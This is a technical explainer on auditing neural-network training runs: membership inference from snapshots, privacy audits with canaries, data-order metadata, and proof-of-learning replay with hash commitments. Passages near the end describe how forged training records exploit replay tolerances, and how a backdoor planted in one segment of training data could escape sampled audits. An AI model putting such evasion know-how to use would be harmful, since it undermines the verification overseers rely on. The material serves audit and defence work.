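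For any single batch, however, most of the effect of training on it fades. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted particular batches at nine points in a training run and tracked the loss on each. The loss on a batch was lowest about 25 steps after the network trained on it, then returned to the level of a model that had never trained on it. This is compatible with the finding of Kuditipudi and colleagues, who pooled many examples and so could detect a remaining effect too small to see in one batch.

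This fading probably also explains why λ rises when snapshots are further apart. In a long segment, the model has lost much of its memory of the earliest examples by the time the trainer saves the next snapshot.

The strength of the trace also depends on the settings of the run. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) measured finished models' loss on every batch they had trained on. It collected 600 of these loss curves from models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves would have been flat if the models had retained all batches equally, but some parts of training left much stronger traces than others.

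Part of the explanation lies in AdamW, the version of Adam that most language models use. At each step it also shrinks the parameters slightly, an operation known as weight decay. The final parameters are therefore a weighted sum of all the earlier updates, in which the update at step i has the weight

c(i) = η(i)w × (1 − η(i+1)w) × … × (1 − η(T)w),

where w is the strength of the weight decay and T is the last step. With a constant η of 0.001 and w of 0.1, each later step reduces the weight of an earlier update by one part in 10,000. After 10,000 further steps, the update keeps about 37% of its original weight. Old data fades faster than this formula implies, because the network's other parameters change as well and an old update no longer suits them. Bergsma and colleagues predict the shape of their curves by combining c(i) with a correction for how far through the run the batch appeared.

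The learning rate η(i), the first factor in the formula, matters most to an auditor. When it is close to zero, an update barely changes the parameters, so the model retains little of that batch. In the experiments, retention disappeared where the learning rate reached zero, and when the rate was cut to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, the best-retained data came from before the cut.

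Language-model trainers often reduce the learning rate towards zero at the end of a run, and many save material such as mathematics, code or high-quality text for this stage. Memorisation tests are therefore weakest at this stage, when the choice of data may matter a great deal.

Bergsma and colleagues also found that the trace shrinks as a model trains on more tokens per parameter. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 71 tokens per parameter. The Pythia models all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, which is about 300 per parameter for the one-billion-parameter model and more than 4,000 for the 70-million-parameter one. That higher ratio may partly explain why the test worked poorly on the smallest Pythia model. If so, an auditor should be cautious about applying the test to other small models trained on very large amounts of text.

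### Looking for a single example

The memorisation test averages over thousands of examples, whereas membership inference tests whether one particular example was in the training data. Researchers developed membership inference mainly to measure privacy risks, such as whether a medical model could reveal that a certain patient's record was in its dataset. Most methods use only the final model, but Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026) worked out how much an auditor gains from earlier snapshots in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*.

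They begin with a system much simpler than a neural network. It receives numbers in batches and after each batch publishes the average of everything received so far. From two consecutive averages, an observer can work out the average of the latest batch exactly:

batch average at step t = t × (overall average at t) − (t − 1) × (overall average at t − 1).

Suppose each batch contains ten numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and someone puts a number 5 above the mean into one batch. This raises that batch's average by 0.5, which is nearly 1.6 standard deviations, because batch averages normally have a standard deviation of about 0.32. After ten batches, the same number raises the overall average by only 0.05, or half a standard deviation. An observer who has only the final average therefore has a much weaker signal, and it weakens further as more data arrives.

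Michel and colleagues show that the two averages immediately before and after the insertion contain all the useful evidence in the sequence. A similar result holds for plain SGD if the auditor sees the parameters after every step and the random variation in batch gradients follows a normal distribution. Let μ be the average gradient over typical data and g* the gradient of the suspected example, both at the parameters θ(t). If the example was not in the batch of n examples, the expected update is −ημ. If it was, the expected update changes by

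−(η/n)(g* − μ).

To test whether training used a particular example, the auditor subtracts the expected update from the actual one and checks whether the remainder points in the direction that the example's gradient would move the parameters. The test gives less weight to directions in which gradients vary a lot. An example is easiest to detect when its gradient is very different from those of typical examples.

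An auditor who can measure losses but can't access the parameters can compare the loss on the example before and after the step. The change in loss is almost the same as ΔM, but without the correction for the validation loss.

### How much the extra snapshots add

Michel and colleagues tested these methods on models trained with differential privacy. This form of training limits how much any one example can affect the result, by capping the length of each example's gradient and adding random noise to the total. The formal guarantee compares training with and without one example. For every set of possible outcomes S,

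Pr(S with the example) ≤ e^ε × Pr(S without it) + δ.

A small ε means strong privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. An auditor can check a claimed value of ε by trying to tell the two cases apart. If a test gives false alarms in a fraction α of the runs without the example and misses it in a fraction β of the runs with it, then ε must be at least

ln((1 − δ − β)/α).

For instance, if a test detects the example 20% of the time with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and δ is negligible, then ε is at least ln 20, or about 3.

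The main experiment trained a one-layer classifier on small pictures of clothing. The researchers divided each run of 2,500 training steps into five phases and saved a snapshot after each phase. They did 1,900 runs and inserted a chosen picture in the last phase of about half of them. The table gives the probability that a test assigned a higher score to a run with the picture than to a run without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

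| What the auditor used | Strong privacy (ε = 1) | Weak privacy (ε = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters before and after the phase | 0.535 | 0.623 |
| Difference in loss before and after the phase | 0.523 | 0.534 |
| Final model only | 0.515 | 0.509 |

At ε = 8, the test on the final model was barely better than guessing and gave a lower bound of zero on ε. The test on the parameters of the two snapshots gave a bound of 0.49, still far below 8. Most of its advantage came from access to the parameters, since comparing losses on the same two snapshots added little.

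The results can be much stronger without privacy noise. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a similar classifier for ten steps and saved the parameters after each one. Their test almost perfectly distinguished runs that used the chosen picture from runs that didn't, while comparing the losses at the first and last snapshots scored about 0.80.

These conditions gave the auditor advantages that an ordinary audit would not. The auditor chose the example, in the main experiment picking the most unusual of 1,000 candidates, and knew when the trainer might have inserted it. An auditor who does not know this must test every segment, and false alarms accumulate. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per segment, an honest run with 18 independent segments has about a 17% chance of at least one false alarm. For a Pythia model with 153 segments, the chance is 79%. A stricter threshold reduces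 false alarms but misses more real cases.

Long segments also weaken the signal. Michel and colleagues note that the theoretical result fails if several updates separate the snapshots or if the optimiser uses past gradients, as Adam does. A GPT-2 segment of 1,000 steps has both problems. By the reasoning in the running-average example, pooling 1,000 equal batches would make the signal of one example about 32 times weaker than in a single step. An auditor with ordinary snapshots of a large language model should therefore expect much less success on a typical passage than these experiments achieved.

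### When the auditor sees every gradient

Some privacy audits avoid the gaps between snapshots by recording the gradient at every step. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 steps with privacy noise and inserted 5,000 canaries, which are artificial items that an auditor plants to look for later. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by about one percentage point. For each canary, the auditor measured how far every noisy gradient pointed in the canary's direction and added up the results.

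Summing the measurements matters because a single step provides very little evidence. A canary used in training shifted the measurement at one step by an average of only about 0.03 standard deviations of the noise. Over 2,500 steps, the average shift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise grows only with its square root, so the total shift was about 50 times larger relative to the noise, or nearly 1.6 standard deviations.

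Agrawal and colleagues then compared the scores of canaries included in training with those of canaries held out. Earlier methods by Steinke and colleagues (2023) and Mahloujifar and colleagues (2025) convert each score into a yes-or-no guess. The new method uses the scores directly and assumes they follow normal distributions. Its bounds are tighter but depend on that assumption, which the earlier methods do not need. The researchers found that the scores in their own runs were close to normally distributed.

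They also introduced three mistakes into the training procedure while still claiming ε = 8. An audit exposes the false claim if its lower bound on ε is above 8.

| Mistake in the training | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the actual gradient limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
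| Twice the declared number of steps | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Examples sampled at twice the declared rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The new method detected all three mistakes. It could show that the privacy claim was false, but an auditor could not tell from a bound above 8 alone which setting was wrong.

The strong results depend heavily on the type of canary. Each one was an artificial gradient that always pushed on the same chosen parameter. Under plain SGD with a constant learning rate, the first and last snapshots alone give the sum of all the gradients for that parameter, so an auditor might need only those two snapshots for canaries like these, even though the experiment recorded every step. The gradient of a real example changes direction as the network learns, so the auditor would need the individual steps to follow it. Artificial canaries also require the trainer's cooperation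 before the run begins, so they don't help an auditor who receives the snapshots of a finished model.

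## Why does an audit need the data order and the position in the run?

When the checks that take little compute leave a segment in doubt, the auditor can try to recompute its steps. The snapshot at the start of the segment supplies the parameters, but the next update also depends on which examples came next and how far the run had got. If the trainer keeps the snapshots but loses the ordering metadata, which records the examples used in each step and epoch, the auditor can't replay the steps.

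### What goes into one update

To recompute a single step, the auditor needs the parameters before it and the following:

| What the auditor needs | What it determines |
|---|---|
| The batch | The examples whose gradients the step averages |
| The epoch and step counters | Which shuffle of the data applies, and how far through it the run has got |
| The learning-rate schedule | How far the step moves the parameters |
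| The random-number state | Dropout, random flips and crops, and any shuffling still to come |
| The optimiser state | The running averages that Adam combines with the new gradient |

An auditor can need the batch sizes as well as the step number to work out the learning rate. In Open-1B, the Gensyn model with snapshots every 100 steps, the learning rate rises for 667 steps to a peak of 0.00045 and then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of that. Donaghy and colleagues tied this curve to the number of tokens processed, because the batch size changes twice during the run. The model had trained on half of its 400 billion tokens at step 42,810, more than 2,000 steps after the halfway point of the step count.

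An auditor also needs to know which updates were skipped. Open-1B's training software skips five updates when the gradient's length exceeds 5, which happened twice, at steps 1,782 and 43,737. An auditor who applied those ten updates would get different weights. The longest gradient of the run, 7.06, occurred during warm-up at step 247 but is not among the skips. Presumably the rule was not yet active, but an auditor would have to confirm that from the code or the log.

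Adam uses the step number directly. Its two running averages, m for the gradients and v for their squares, change as follows:

m(t) = β1 m(t−1) + (1 − β1) g(t)

v(t) = β2 v(t−1) + (1 − β2) g(t)²

Both averages start at zero, so they are too small in the first steps. Adam corrects for this bias by dividing m by 1 − β1^t and v by 1 − β2^t. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the size of the update is

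η × m/√v × √(1 − β2^t)/(1 − β1^t).

With the common settings β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, the last factor is 0.0998/0.651, or about 0.153, at step 10 and almost exactly 1 at step 10,000. The same stored m and v therefore give an update about 6.5 times smaller at step 10 than at step 10,000. If an auditor loads the averages but restarts the counter from zero, the first replayed steps will be far too small, even if the trainer was honest.

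This effect depends on the settings and shrinks as the run proceeds. With β2 = 0.999, the factor is within 0.4% of 1 by step 5,000. Open-1B uses β2 = 0.95, so its factor is about 0.97 at step 10. Later in a run, the counter matters mainly because it determines the learning rate and which batch is used.

### How much the order of two batches matters

Suppose the trainer used batch a and then batch b, but the record lists them the other way round. Under plain SGD, the first step moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg_a. The gradient of b has changed slightly by then, to about g_b − ηH_b g_a, where H_b is the Hessian of b's loss (the matrix of second derivatives). With all gradients and Hessians taken at θ, the two orders give

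a then b: θ − ηg_a − ηg_b + η²H_b g_a

b then a: θ − ηg_a − ηg_b + η²H_a g_b

and the first result minus the second is

η²(H_b g_a − H_a g_b).

*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) proves this formula for smooth losses, and *Commutator Memory* (2026) puts the remaining error at order η³.

A model with one parameter is enough to check the formula. Let g_a = θ − 1 and g_b = 3(θ + 1), and start at θ = 0 with η = 0.1. If a comes first, its gradient is −1 and θ moves to 0.1. The gradient of b is then 3.3, and θ ends at −0.23. If b comes first, θ moves to −0.3, the gradient of a is −1.3, and θ ends at −0.17. The first result minus the second is −0.06. The second derivatives are 1 for a and 3 for b, so the formula gives 0.01 × (3 × (−1) − 1 × 3), which is also −0.06. The match is exact because both losses are quadratic.

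The terms in η are the same in both orders, so order is a second-order effect. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) extends this to any number of batches, where all orders agree in the terms proportional to the learning rate and first differ in the terms with its square. Using the wrong examples has a first-order effect, since replacing a with another batch c would change the result by about η(g_a − g_c). Halving the learning rate halves this change but quarters the effect of swapping the order, so an auditor will usually find wrong data easier to detect than the right data in the wrong order.

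Small effects of batch order can still add up over many steps. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) derives the second-order term for k batches, a sum over every pair of an earlier and a later batch. A segment of 1,000 steps has 499,500 such pairs. Many of their contributions cancel in a random order, but reshuffling the whole segment can still move its endpoint much further than a single swap would.

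The second-order rule also assumes an optimiser without memory. According to *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026), stored averages raise the effect of reordering from η² to η. The simplest example is momentum, which moves the parameters by −ηm, with m updated as in Adam. Ignoring the curvature isolates the effect of memory, because the gradients then stay the same in either order. If m starts at zero, β1 is 0.9 and the two gradients are −1 and 3, then with the −1 first, m is −0.1 and then 0.21, and θ moves by −0.11η in total. With the 3 first, m is 0.3 and then 0.17, and θ moves by −0.47η. The gap is 0.36η, compared with 6η² under plain SGD, so at η = 0.001 it is 60 times as large.

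In this example, most of the gap closes over the next few dozen steps, because both gradients eventually get the same total weight. With Adam, the gap may not close, because the order also changes v, which Adam divides by.

### When rounding hides a swap

An auditor on different hardware sees the effect of a swap mixed with rounding differences. Suppose the learning rate is η, the typical curvature of the loss is h, and rounding changes each gradient by a fraction ε of its length |g|. Rounding in one step then moves the parameters by roughly ηε|g|, while a swap under plain SGD moves them by roughly η²h|g|, so the swap has the larger effect if ηh is greater than ε.

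In the one-parameter example, ηh is at least 0.1, far above the 32-bit rounding error of about 10^−7. In a large network, the curvature is close to zero in many directions, and rounding can easily hide a swap there. Arithmetic with fewer digits makes this worse. A common 16-bit format keeps only eight binary digits, so a single rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%.

A swap of two batches is also harder to distinguish from rounding error over a long segment, because rounding adds a new error at every step while the swap happens once. Under plain SGD, a falling learning rate also makes the swap harder to distinguish, because a tenfold fall makes the rounding error in each update ten times smaller and the effect of the swap a hundred times smaller. If the two batches have nearly the same gradients and curvature, swapping them changes almost nothing on any hardware.

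An auditor can test whether replay detects a change in batch order by replaying a segment several times as declared and once with two batches swapped. If the result of the swapped replay falls within the spread of the others, the auditor can use replay to confirm which batches the segment contained, but not their exact order.

### Why the epoch number matters

Training for several epochs repeats the same examples, so an auditor cannot tell from the dataset alone which pass a step belongs to. If one pass takes 1,000 steps and the trainer counts from zero, step 2,350 is step 350 of the third pass. To rebuild its batch, the auditor needs the shuffle used for that pass and the position within it. Trainers commonly seed each shuffle with the run's seed and the epoch number. With the wrong epoch number, the auditor gets a different set of examples at almost every step, which is a first-order error.

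In the toy network that predicts y as θx, two runs can use each example twice, have records that differ only in the second shuffle, and still end with different values of θ. The first epoch used the example with x = 1 and then the one with x = 2, which took θ from 1 to 1.52. θ ends at 1.8008 if the second epoch repeats that order and at 1.8408 if it reverses it.

The record also has to state whether the trainer reshuffled the data between epochs. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained a network on arithmetic modulo 9,973, using the same examples in four kinds of order. The training set covered only 0.3% of the possible inputs. With a new random order in every epoch, test accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. With two orders that stayed fixed across epochs, one of them random, it reached 99.5% by epochs 487 and 659. A fourth order, designed to interfere with learning, kept the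 network from learning at all.

LeDoux explains the result with the same product of Hessian and gradient that appears in the swap formula. If the order changes every epoch, the contributions from consecutive batches point in random directions and largely cancel, but a fixed order can push the network in the same direction each time. An audit of the examples alone could not distinguish the four runs. This evidence comes from a single-author preprint and one artificial task, so it is weak support for claims about language models, many of which hardly repeat their data, but it suggests that a declaration such as "random order, seed 42" may leave out something important.

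In a run with several data sources, one epoch number may not be enough. The trainer could go through a small collection of mathematics three times before it finishes the web pages once, so each source needs its own epoch counter.

### How Open-1B keeps track

Open-1B uses a data order that does not depend on the machines. As described by Donaghy and colleagues, the software builds it as follows:

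1. A random-number generator seeded only with the run's seed picks the source of the next document. There are four sources: general web pages, educational web pages, code, and mathematics and science. The odds allow for document length, so mathematics and science make up 8% of the tokens but only about 1.6% of the documents.
2. Each source consists of many files, called shards. For each source and epoch, a second generator shuffles the shards. Its seed combines the run's seed, a hash of the source's name (a fixed-length code computed from it) and the epoch number.
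3. A third generator shuffles the documents within each shard. Its seed contains the same three items and the shard.
4. The software joins the chosen documents into one long stream, with a separator after each, and cuts the stream into windows of 4,097 tokens. The model reads the first 4,096 and has to predict the token that follows each of them.
5. A fixed schedule assigns a consecutive range of windows to each step. In the main part of the run, each step takes 1,152.

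The software divides the work among the GPUs only after this. With R devices numbered from zero, window m goes to the device whose number is the remainder when m is divided by R. Window 1,000 would go to device 40 in a cluster of 48 and to device 16 in a cluster of 24, but its text and step would be the same. An auditor with one device can process all the windows of a step in turn.

The choice of hash also matters, because the shuffle has to be the same after a restart. Python's built-in hash of a piece of text can change each time the program starts, which would change the shuffle too. Open-1B uses SHA-256, a standard function that always gives the same result for the same name.

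To resume from a snapshot, the software needs only a record of how many documents it has taken from each source, each source's epoch counter, the exact state of the generator that picks sources, and the unfinished window. It can rebuild the shuffles from their seeds. The record should take up a few tens of kilobytes at most, a tiny fraction of the snapshot's size. Since Open-1B trained without dropout, the record doesn't have to cover random choices inside the network.

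Restarts gave the record some practical testing. Engineering problems split the run into seven parts, and each restart went back to the latest snapshot and repeated some steps. Donaghy and colleagues compared hashes of the training state to check that the repeated steps matched the earlier ones. The epoch counters were tested less, because the run covered only 89% of each source and no document was repeated.

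Reproducing an order built this way requires an exact copy of the data. If the auditor's copy lacked a single document, the shuffle of that document's shard could change, and later windows would begin at different places in the text. Both altered data and an innocent gap in the archive would therefore show up in a replay, but the auditor might not be able to tell from the replay alone which had occurred.

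### Recovering the order from the model

If the record is missing, an auditor can get some information about the order from the snapshots. A model usually shows the strongest memory of a segment's data at the next snapshot, so the memorisation test can match data to segments. Choi and colleagues use this to test a claimed order. They take the change in memorisation for a sample of all the training data, find the median, and count how many examples from the claimed segment lie above it. If the claimed order had nothing to do with the run, about half would, and a count of 65 or more out of 100 would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The auditor can also pool the counts from all the snapshots.

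The test needs at least two snapshots per epoch. With only one, each segment would contain the whole dataset, whatever the order. Even with more snapshots, the test compares sets of examples and ignores their order within a segment, so it can't distinguish between the roughly 10^2,567 possible orders of a segment of 1,000 different batches.

A finished model retains a trace of the order in which it saw its training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues measured a correlation between a passage's position in the run and the probability the model gives that passage. Because some passages are easier to predict than others, they first divided this probability by the one from a reference model, ideally one trained on almost the same data in a different order. This reduced the number of passages they needed about tenfold.

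The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1 for models tested on their own training order. A correlation of 0.01 is undetectable with 10,000 passages, but with a million it is ten standard deviations from zero, and the probability of that happening by chance is about 10^−23.

This test is sensitive enough to tell one epoch from another. For the Pythia models trained on deduplicated data, the trainers reshuffled the data before the second pass. The table gives the probability that an unrelated model would show a correlation at least as strong, based on 100,000 sampled passages.

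| Deduplicated Pythia model | Order of the first pass | Order of the second pass | Order of the non-deduplicated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 9 × 10^−13 | 2 × 10^−14 | 0.96 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.91 | 0.81 | 10^−60 |
| 6.9 billion | 2 × 10^−173 | 10^−38 | not reported |
| 12 billion | 3 × 10^−233 | 4 × 10^−23 | 0.93 |

The data orders of both passes are clearly detectable in three of the four models. In the two largest models, the first pass left stronger evidence than the second, although models generally remember recent data better. This may be because the second pass was incomplete and used lower learning rates.

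The 2.8-billion-parameter model shows no trace of its declared order but matches the order of the other dataset. Using the ordering metadata, without any replay, Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that this widely used model probably trained on the non-deduplicated data and that its public label is wrong. An earlier version of the same model does match its declared order. The mix-up would also explain why *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* found a mismatch between this model's snapshots and its data order.

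Traces of the data order from older epochs become harder to detect. Kuditipudi and colleagues trained a model with about three million parameters on short stories for ten epochs, reshuffling each time. At the end, they could usually detect the orders of the last four or five epochs. In a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, they could still detect the order of the first epoch after another 544 billion tokens of training, but they needed 64 million tokens of test passages.

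All of these tests check whether the model fits a proposed order. They cannot reconstruct an order that nobody recorded, because a correlation of 0.01 leaves the position of any single passage almost unknown. A trainer who won't publish the whole order can still allow a test by disclosing part of it, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles. If the data was ordered from easy to hard instead of randomly, even an unrelated model could show a correlation.

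Even a model's output can distinguish runs that differed in their final data order. Three public snapshots of OLMo 2 were trained on the same final 50 billion tokens, each in a different order. Kuditipudi and colleagues generated text with one snapshot and compared the probabilities that all three gave it. With 640 tokens of text, the median probability that chance would produce as good a match was about 0.006 for the one-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for the seven-billion-parameter one, though individual trials varied widely. Rounding differences can also make two runs diverge, so such a match identifies a particular model but does not prove which data order produced it.

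The order of larger blocks of training leaves a trace in the activations, the values a network computes as it processes text. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on six datasets in succession. Each contained questions and answers about different famous people, whose names were replaced with invented ones so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. They then asked the model about these names and averaged the activations for each dataset. Along one direction in activation space, the six averages lay in exactly the order of training.

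Linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations, could also tell names in the first dataset from names in the last. They were right more than 90% of the time on names left out of their training. After the model trained for 30 more epochs on all six datasets mixed together, probes were still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a two-stage version, the model itself learned to report which stage a name came from, with 79.8% accuracy.

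The signal was much weaker for individual training examples. When every name appeared in both stages but with different questions, probes identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed the signal completely. Training on one dataset for 15 epochs instead of 5 also moved its position along the training-order direction towards the "recent" end, so an auditor might mistake heavier training for later training.

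To train such a probe, an auditor needs some examples whose stage is known. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that an auditor could instead find the direction by fine-tuning a model, then use it to study the order of the original training data. This might work because the direction was almost the same in four separate fine-tuning runs with different data, but they did not test the idea.

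## Can re-running the steps between two snapshots confirm the claimed run?

If an auditor replays a segment using the ordering metadata and the result closely matches the next snapshot, that is good evidence that the declared data and settings lead from one snapshot to the other. Replay takes as much computation as training, so auditors replay only a sample of segments. This will usually expose a trainer who departed from the declared procedure throughout the run, but it will probably miss a single altered segment.

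### Fixing the record before the audit

If the trainer could edit the record after learning which segments the auditor had picked, it could correct those segments and leave the rest false. Berghoff's *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed preventing this with a hash tree, a standard cryptographic tool.

With a secure hash function, nobody can in practice find different data that gives the same hash. The trainer hashes every item in the record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, the root. It signs and publishes the root before the audit. Any later change to the record would change the root, so publishing it commits the trainer to the whole record without revealing it. To prove that an item belongs to the record, the trainer shows the item and one neighbouring hash from each level of the resulting tree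 below the root. For 1,024 items, that is ten hashes.

For each snapshot, Berghoff's record contains the step number, the weights, the list of examples used before the next snapshot, and any optimiser or random-number state needed to continue. It also contains the network's design, the training settings and a hash of every training example. The auditor can therefore check that the data for a segment are the data the trainer committed to, and the trainer can keep the data for other segments private. This check does not show whether the data are harmless, so an auditor worried about poisoned examples has to inspect the data separately.

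Berghoff assumed deterministic training, so replaying an honestly reported run gives exactly the reported weights. Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning for hardware on which rounding varies between runs. Their trainer keeps a similar log of the weights every k steps, the batches, hashes of the data and the settings. The trainer then encrypts the log so that only the auditor can read it, and signs and timestamps it so that nobody else can copy it and claim the model.

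On hardware that doesn't reproduce results exactly, the auditor can't check a replay against the record by comparing hashes, because a difference in the last digit of one weight gives a completely different hash. The trainer has to hand over the weights themselves for the segments under audit.

The auditor must also check the starting values. If the trainer claims a random start, the auditor tests whether each layer's weights fit the distribution the trainer claims to have used. Jia and colleagues found that a ResNet-20 failed this test after an average of seven training steps and a ResNet-50 after one, so an ordinary model that has trained even briefly would not pass as a random start. A trainer who began with an existing model must supply a proof for that model too.

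### Replaying one segment

With the record fixed, the auditor does the following:

1. Pick a segment and ask the trainer for its two snapshots, its list of batches and its data.
2. Check these against the published commitment.
3. Load the first snapshot, including the optimiser state.
4. Run the k declared steps.
5. Measure the distance between the replayed weights and the reported ones.
6. Accept the segment if the distance is no larger than the tolerance.

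If the optimiser keeps running averages, the auditor should compare those as well, because the next segment starts from them. Each segment must also end at the same snapshot where the next one starts. Otherwise, every segment could pass on its own without the segments forming one continuous run.

Jia and colleagues call the distance in step 5 the reproduction error:

ε(t) = ‖W′(t+k) − W(t+k)‖,

where W′ stands for the replayed weights and W for the reported ones. The usual distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between them.

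An error of 0.5 between the replayed and reported weights might be tiny for one network and huge for another. Jia and colleagues therefore divide the largest error in a run by a reference distance, which is the distance between two models trained from scratch on the same data with different starting values and batch orders. A normalised error near 1 means the replay is about as far from the reported weights as an independently trained model would be.

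For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs of 390 steps, replaying one step at a time gave a normalised error of about 0.001. Replaying all 78,000 steps from the same starting values and in the same batch order gave an error of about 0.95, which deterministic settings reduced only to about 0.57. Saving a snapshot once per epoch reduced the error more than deterministic settings did and did not slow training. The learning rate made little difference unless it was as high as 1, which made training unstable.

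### How large a difference to accept

The tolerance has to be larger than the errors of honest replays and smaller than the reference distance. For single steps, that leaves a range from 0.001 to 1. But a dishonest trainer can leave out a few examples or add some undeclared ones, which may move the weights only slightly further than rounding does. A tolerance halfway up the range would miss many such changes.

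A tolerance close to the errors from replaying honest segments creates the opposite problem, because false alarms accumulate here too. If 1% of honest segments exceed the tolerance, an auditor who replays 50 independent segments and rejects the run if any of them fails will reject about 39% of honest trainers. To reject only 1% of them, the auditor needs a tolerance that only about one honest segment in 5,000 exceeds. Estimating such a low rate directly would take many thousands of honest replays.

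Jia and colleagues suggested setting one tolerance before the audit, for instance at the average size of a few training updates. Their analysis treated the rounding noise as equally large at every step. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, largely the same team, called that assumption oversimplified because the noise depends on the current weights and settings as well as the hardware. A single tolerance can therefore be too loose in some cases, and they showed experimentally that false records can exploit this.

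Under mild assumptions about the noise, it can be proved that for any required share of honest steps, there is a smallest tolerance that accepts that share. If the false updates follow a known distribution, it can also be proved that there is a largest tolerance that keeps false acceptances below a given limit. If the largest allowed tolerance is below the smallest needed one, no tolerance can satisfy both requirements. The proofs do not give a method for finding the best value, which remains an open problem.

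Scaling the tolerance to the size of the update is a partial remedy. Fang and colleagues suggest accepting a step only if the replayed and reported updates differ by less than the length of the shorter one, which also keeps the angle between them below 60 degrees. In their tests, the rule stopped every attack known at the time, but they could not prove that it would stop others.

Nguyen and colleagues also scale the error, dividing it by the distance moved during the segment. For example, if the reported segment moves the toy network from 1 to 1.52 and the replay ends at 1.56, the error is 0.04 and the movement is 0.52, so the relative error is about 8%. To set the tolerance, the auditor trains a reference model under the same settings and replays segments of that honest run.

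The full system, which also includes statistical checks, rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of network. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one training run, mostly to train the reference model. The replays for each submitted run took less than 1.5 seconds. The networks had at most 500,000 parameters. For a large language model, training a complete reference model would remove the main advantage of replaying only a sample.

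### How many segments to replay

Suppose a run has m segments, the trainer has altered a of them, and the auditor replays v segments chosen at random. Berghoff gives the probability that the auditor picks none of the altered ones:

(1 − a/m) × (1 − a/(m−1)) × … × (1 − a/(m−v+1)) ≈ e^(−av/m).

With 1,000 segments, 10 of them altered and 50 replayed, this probability is about 60%, so the auditor has about a 40% chance of catching the trainer. The table shows how strongly the result depends on the number of altered segments.

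| Altered segments out of 1,000 | Chance that 50 random replays include at least one | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| 10 | 40% | 258 |
| 100 | over 99% | 29 |

Replaying only some of the segments is more likely to catch a widespread deviation than an isolated one. A provider who saves money by skipping part of every batch alters every segment, so replaying even one could expose the skipping. The examples needed to plant a backdoor might all fit into one segment, and the auditor would have to replay almost the entire run to be confident of finding that segment.

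An altered segment may also contain more undeclared training than its share of the record suggests. Berghoff points out that only a replay can confirm how many steps the trainer took between two snapshots.

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every altered segment it replays. If half of them fall within the tolerance, the 40% chance drops to about 22%.

The trainer must not be able to predict which segments the auditor will check. Nguyen and colleagues therefore choose them with a public random number, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, that is generated only after the trainer has published its commitment. To save storage, their trainer commits to one epoch at a time, learns which segments of that epoch the auditor will check, and deletes the rest. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. However, their formula for the chance of detection holds only if the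 choices stay hidden until the trainer has committed to the whole run, so committing one epoch at a time weakens the guarantee.

Replaying even a small sample of steps can reveal a lot of private data if the trainer used the data many times. In the ResNet-20 run, replaying one step from each of the 200 epochs would repeat only about 0.26% of the training, but by a formula from Jia and colleagues, the auditor would see about 40% of the training examples. When a language model is trained in a single pass over its data, the share of the data that the auditor sees is only about the same as the share of the steps replayed.

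### Checking the largest updates first

Jia and colleagues have the auditor compute the distance between consecutive snapshots, sort the segments in each epoch by that distance, and replay the largest. This is meant to catch a forgery that joins two unrelated runs. In their experiments, the jump at the join was about as large as the reference distance and much larger than any genuine update. Replaying the largest update in each epoch would find it, whereas replaying one random step per epoch would have only a 1 in 390 chance of doing so.

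This works for that forgery but not in general. Fang and colleagues point out that checking a sample is enough only if any invalid update in the run guarantees an invalid one in the sample. An auditor cannot tell from an update's length whether the others are valid. A trainer who knows the selection rule may also be able to influence which updates the auditor checks. Finding a small sample that provides this guarantee is another open problem.

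An auditor can still replay the largest updates as well as a random selection, as Jia and colleagues suggested. The random replays give the detection probabilities in the table, and the largest-first replays catch crude joins with little extra work.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

In OVIG, Su and colleagues replay segments in the usual way but compare the results differently. The auditor computes the gradient on the same batch at both the replayed and the reported end snapshots, then compares the two gradients entry by entry.

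The Hessian determines how much a small difference in the weights changes the gradient, so the comparison is more sensitive to differences in directions where the loss curves strongly. In the toy network, a difference of 0.01 in θ changes the gradient by 0.01 on the example with x = 1 and by 0.04 on the example with x = 2. The plain distance between the weights is 0.01 in both cases.

OVIG also compares gradients by the distribution of their errors rather than by a single number. In a gradient with a million entries, an error of 1 in a single entry and an error of 0.001 in every entry both give a Euclidean distance of 1, although the first might come from targeted tampering and the second from rounding. OVIG sorts the errors by size and checks them at a series of percentiles, from the 1st up to the maximum. It does this for both the absolute errors and the errors relative to the size of each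 entry. A segment passes only if the error at every checked percentile is within its bound.

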